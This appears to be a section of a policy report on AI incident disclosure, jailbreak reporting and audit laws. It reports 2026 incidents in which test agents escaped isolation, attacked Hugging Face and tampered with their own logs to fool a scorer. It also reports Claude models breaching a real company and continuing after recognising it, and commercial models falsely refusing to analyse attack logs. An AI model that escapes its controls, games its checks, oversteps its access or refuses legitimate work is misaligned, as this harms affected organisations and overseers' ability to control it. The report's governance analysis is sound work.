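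The legal protection Longpre and Appel want is a safe harbour, in which developers publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. Without one, a person who tests a safeguard may be violating the terms of service, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) had already argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

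In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds partly on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A company's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors, or another company whose systems the tester reaches by accident. The federal policy concerns security research, so someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can't be sure it applies.

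The proposed centre would send each report to every affected developer and set a date for publication. Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers need details such as the model version and whether the person used the website or an API, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

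FLARE-AI users need to answer six questions to produce one report for many recipients. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, which is encouraging but doesn't commit them to act on the reports.

### What companies accept

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and let the company grade the finding against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to publication. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer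 whose model has the same flaw.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, share it with other developers, and publish it once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of the government's intervention in June. Their reason is that biological jailbreaks are at least as dangerous but are still covered by the closed programme.

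Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google instead directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to explain how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

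This is one person's experience, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could benefit from a larger disclosure system. But the exclusions are in the companies' published rules. FAR.AI's tests found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to break than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so two of the companies that most need these reports have made them difficult to submit.

Some secrecy is justified because criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. A time-limited NDA would deal with most of that risk, while a permanent one mostly protects the company's reputation. NDAs can also hide an incident. In 2016, two hackers copied data about 57 million of Uber's users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign NDAs. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

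Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and eventually publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. The time to fix would be more useful, because a high number of jailbreaks may only mean that a company pays well for reports.

### Rules for reporting incidents

Reporting a flaw is mostly voluntary, but several laws require companies to report incidents. The table compares three cybersecurity rules with three for AI.

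| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber authority or response team | Not usually | Applies through national laws, due by October 2024; several countries were late |
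| US securities rules | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Took effect in December 2023 |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | Passed in 2022, but duties begin only with CISA's final rule, which it postponed to May 2026 |
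| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Only yearly anonymous summaries, from 2027 | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
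| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cyber breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not usually | Voluntary, published in July 2025; supports a legal duty the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026 |

The cybersecurity deadlines are mostly shorter, and their triggers are broader. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident. Three parts require actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Under that wording, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to California unless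 it led to death or injury. The EU Code's deadline for cyber breaches does cover stolen weights.

The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

None of the AI rules in the table appears to require developers to tell an organisation when their model has broken into its systems. A real case arose in July 2026.

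### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on very difficult hacking exercises when the models got out of the test environment. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. People at the two companies learned of the escape in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet | One OpenAI team notices |
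| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an internal service to fail | The leaders of the response don't know about the board; tests resume after repairs |
| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in that week by an autonomous AI system | Nobody outside knows whose system it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still doesn't know it is responsible |
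| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | OpenAI starts to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI knows |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone knows |

The dates come from OpenAI's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

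The isolation of the tests failed, and two other controls that should have stopped the attack weren't in use. OpenAI wasn't running its software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had also left off the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, the customer setup cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

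Escalation also failed. The team that saw the message board in May did not reach the people handling the July incident, who might otherwise not have restarted the tests.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A fair test would use an incident the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

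OpenAI has since extended this monitoring. Severe alerts now page a person, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also tightened isolation and written clearer rules about who can stop or restart a test. An auditor could check the 30-minute rule quite easily by triggering a harmless alert on a Sunday night.

Hugging Face's disclosure also revealed a problem with other companies' safeguards. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so staff had to run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers. A developer is unlikely to find this sort of false refusal by measuring ordinary traffic, because little of that traffic comes from customers investigating a break-in.

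Under California's law, only the deception clause seems likely to apply to this incident, since nobody was hurt. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. It is debatable whether this counts as subverting OpenAI's controls and whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If both are true, the 15 days would have run until 4 August if counted from the day OpenAI made the connection, but would have ended before the attack began if counted from the first sighting in May. OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, faster than any of the AI rules would have required.

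### Anthropic's search of its own records

Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company could reach two of the three organisations and that neither had noticed anything.

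In the most serious case, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. The failure was more ordinary than OpenAI's, because it began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The test machines had internet access that neither company knew about, and Claude had been told it had none. Nobody had properly checked the connections or watched the logs during the tests. As at OpenAI, the safeguards for customers were off.

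Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems broadly fair for the model that stopped when it realised its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic has promised more monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that supply its tests.

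The January incident that this search missed involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek, and went unnoticed for about seven months.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes from the July disclosure that the records needed to establish what happened may belong to the company whose AI did the damage, and that the company may not look at them unless something outside prompts it to. A legal duty to search test logs regularly would have helped here, but a duty to report would not, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report.

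### Near misses and missing reports

In May, OpenAI's team saw a near miss in which agents had reached the internet without permission but hadn't yet broken into another company. Probably none of the AI rules in the table would have required a report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, and that no widely used system collects reports of near misses in AI.

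The aviation industry learned to value reports of near misses after a crash in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before it shares what it has learned. The aviation regulator pays for the system. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, it doesn't use the reports to punish people, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days.

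This would be harder to copy for AI. There are thousands of airline crews but only a few frontier developers, so a detailed report about an escaped model would often reveal the company even without its name. The recipient would also need enough expertise to understand the reports and enough distance from regulators for engineers to trust it. Still, a short warning that agents were finding ways to communicate between supposedly separate tests could have been useful to every other developer in May, even without describing the method.

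People's reports matter even where companies have automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Public incident databases are incomplete because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what the press has covered or someone has volunteered. They also define incidents differently; the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition requires harm. Counts can also differ. Anthropic described six test runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company, but someone else might reasonably count six. A researcher who wanted to compare developers' incident rates, as an earlier section suggested, would first have to decide how to count incidents.

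California may eventually get better data, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says the state still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Who investigates

A company that investigates its own incident decides which questions to ask. In August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages. The outside investigators improved on OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI described the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any of the exercises, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as honest.

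The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. This left out the sighting in May, the first response on 5 July and the week it took OpenAI to realise it was responsible. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't stop them. Forlini also notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report, which is reassuring about the week the report covers.

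According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Those researchers would still need the company's permission. By contrast, when a plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and decides for itself what to examine. It looks for causes rather than legal blame, and by law its conclusions about the cause cannot be used in lawsuits for damages.

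The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts who studied major incidents. Its best-known report, from 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Few private reviewers would publish such findings about a company if they needed its permission for their next review.

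The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. It was also easy to abolish, because an executive order had created it and the Department of Homeland Security appointed its members. In January 2025 the department dismissed all of them while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI investigation board would be stronger if it were established by law, with its own budget and the power to demand records.

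### Does disclosure do harm?

Publishing a flaw can help attackers until everyone has the fix. The danger lasts longest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies, and for jailbreaks that still work after small changes. In those cases it is better to publish the severity, the affected models and the dates, but withhold the prompt. In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents but withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

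If a developer keeps a problem secret, other developers won't know to check for it. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

The worry about punishing candour is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks might later help people sue its developer, which gives the developer a reason to leave reports unanswered. The Fable 5 case is unlikely to have reassured developers, since a product was off the market for more than two weeks because of one disputed report. The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents they disclosed (see the next section), while a developer that never searched its logs has avoided all these problems.

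Some cybersecurity laws reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident. Under NIS2, a company doesn't become more liable merely by notifying the authorities, and CIRCIA restricts the use of companies' reports against them in court. Neither law excuses the underlying negligence, and AI laws shouldn't either. The penalty for hiding an incident, or for failing to look for one, should be clearly larger than the penalty for reporting one late.

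## Laws and agreements that require AI audits

Most of the outside reviews described so far happened because a company agreed to them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire auditors every year. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

| Law or agreement | Who is covered | What someone checks, and against what | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
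|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own safety framework | An auditor the company hires | The public and the state, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the state sues |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers of the same size | No audit; the company publishes its framework and risk summaries | The company | The public; the state also gets summaries on internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
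| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Auditors' qualifications and conduct | A state agency | The public sees who is registered; audit reports go to the audited company | The auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls on frontier models; no common criteria yet | An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
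| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | How the developer assesses and reduces large-scale risks | The developer, outside evaluators under the Code, and the European Commission if it chooses | The EU AI Office | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | An independent auditor | The public | Nothing under this law for a bad score; fines of up to $1,500 per violation for skipping the audit |

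### Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The computing threshold in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois bill, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer that reached the same capabilities with computing below the threshold would have no audit duty, however dangerous its models were.

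Each covered company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it runs internally. The Act lets the company choose the thresholds and tests, so an auditor mostly checks whether the company did what it promised. A company that promised one week of testing and did it would comply. This standard is undemanding at present, given how poorly companies' frameworks scored in SaferAI's grading.

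The auditor's report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This could be the most useful part, because it lets the auditor criticise a control that complies with a weak framework.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for this kind of work. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

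Auditors can see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. Some restriction is sensible, but an auditor who leaves without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding, and nobody could recheck the work later.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It's unclear how much more the state can see. One clause gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access on request, but with the same redactions. Another exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators apparently expected officials to have some.

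The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework or skipping the audit, but not for an unfavourable report alone. Nobody else can sue under the Act, and it doesn't let the state take a model off the market. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. A company could choose to pay the fine to avoid a year of scrutiny, although the bad publicity would probably cost it more.

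From 1 January 2028, the Act requires a company to follow a framework and to hire an auditor every year, but it sets no date for the first report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start gives people about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

### California and Virginia

Illinois copied much of its law from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, according to MultiState, but those provisions were dropped. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature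 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. California has the company side of this bargain in place, but the report acknowledges that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

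In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws relevant to AI audits. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can suspend or remove an organisation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

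No developer has to use one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to use one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but does not have to treat it as decisive. Dropping the presumption was probably right, since nobody yet knows how often such audits would be wrong, but it leaves developers with little reason to pay for one.

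AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what a registered auditor's report must contain, including the limits of the audit and any gaps in the evidence or access. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

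To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, and pays a fee that can't exceed the cost of running the scheme. The law sets no exam, minimum years of experience or insurance requirement, so registration shouldn't keep out small expert groups, but it is also very weak evidence of competence. The final version of the law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the audited company during the audit, whereas an earlier version barred them from working there for 12 months afterward.

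Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the state's technology commission to study whether to create a framework for verification organisations that check AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage (Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026)). The study must cover existing standards, methods for measuring whether safeguards work, other states' approaches, and the cost. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, so its forecast may be optimistic.

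### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes Grok, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems.
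- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is sound, and large banks organise their controls in much the same way. It also covers internal testing, where the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic began. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

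In December the companies agreed to deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

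The auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has written the standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, so six auditors might apply six sets of criteria, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 30 December and still have no findings a year later.

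The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, the loophole Desai complained about. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms sell audits, but the SOC 2 market shows that their worry is reasonable. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves room for a company to hire a team to test one model for a few weeks and count that as the third layer.

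### The European Union

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers of any of these laws. It covers all general-purpose models but puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These developers must test their models (including by simulated attack), reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

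The Act doesn't require these developers to hire an auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce their duties itself. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

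The commitment to outside evaluation is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test each covered model, unless the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but developers could come to rely on it routinely by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable applied.

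The Code also gives outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and protects them from legal retaliation for good-faith work. Developers send their safety reports to the EU AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

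The first big test of these powers concerns the models that escaped. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Some lawyers think the Commission may lack jurisdiction, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. However, the Code calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the exemption applies, the Act wouldn't cover the internal tests behind some of the worst known incidents. Illinois law avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use.

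For "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, the EU AI Act relies on standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that any system meeting the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. Most developers of high-risk systems may assess compliance without an outside body.

### Plans in Britain and Congress

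Britain has no law that requires AI audits. In its 2025 roadmap, the government aims to build a market in which companies choose to buy them. It plans to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and guidance on what information they should get, as steps towards professional certification. It also set aside £11 million for research into new assurance methods. Developing the profession first makes sense while technical standards are immature, but a market also needs customers, and the roadmap doesn't require any developer to buy an audit.

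In the United States, the VET AI Act, which senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance. A much stricter 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would stop companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

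OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026, the same week that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act was under discussion. According to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires equivalent audits. Duball described Congress as at an impasse in September, and any bill it doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses.

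### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.2 complies as long as the employer publishes the number.

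Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

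Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because a small fine may be cheaper than giving plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

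Illinois should achieve better coverage than New York because it will have only a few companies to watch, and from January 2027 each must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. But the state still depends on companies to report how much computing they used. Like the New York law, the Illinois law is also weak because it doesn't set a level of safety or fairness that audited companies must reach.

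### Mandates, voluntary schemes and government testing

The best argument for mandatory audits is that voluntary schemes miss the companies that most need them. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, and in FAR.AI's tests the developers with the weakest safeguards were also among those that made jailbreaks hard to report. Under voluntary schemes, careful companies also face burdens that their rivals avoid, including delays and the risk of leaks. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

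Opponents reply that laws are requiring audits before the methods are ready. The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. A badly designed mandate can waste money and also do harm, because readers may trust an audit that checked very little. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, which could require one developer to pay for several overlapping audits.

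The lack of standards is a problem, but waiting won't necessarily solve it, because auditors improve their methods by doing audits. It is harder to decide how specific the law should be. Detailed tests would soon be out of date, while a loose requirement lets companies choose easy tests. A reasonable compromise is to let an agency revise the criteria every year or two. California has created such a process but doesn't require audits. Illinois requires audits without such criteria, and could require auditors with a Californian designation if California's work goes well.

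Voluntary audits can start sooner than legally required ones. The accord's auditors should start a year before Illinois's. Voluntary audits can also go deeper. METR's team works inside Anthropic because the company invited it, whereas a legal minimum might lead a company's lawyers to offer only the access the law requires. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" (Duball). But a company can withdraw what it offers voluntarily, most easily when an audit is about to produce bad news.

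Governments could also do the testing themselves. Their staff take no fees from developers and, unlike private auditors, can use classified knowledge of weapons. AISI and its American counterpart have already found serious weaknesses. But Trump defended self-policing on the grounds that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Governments also struggle to match the salaries of the companies they would test, though these two institutes have hired capable people.

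Political judgement is a bigger concern, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed in June. In August, leading AI companies and the US government agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government hasn't made the rules public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outsiders can't judge the tests if they don't know the criteria. Testing a model also reveals little about whether its developer removes old accounts or investigates alerts, so government tests are better for assessing weapons risks than for assessing company-wide controls.

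A mandate seems the better choice for those controls, but the Gujarat trial shows that it may achieve little if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois has banned auditor fees that depend on the audit's result but still lets the developer choose its auditor. The Act covers so few developers that the state could assign auditors itself and recover the cost through the fees it already charges developers for running the Act.
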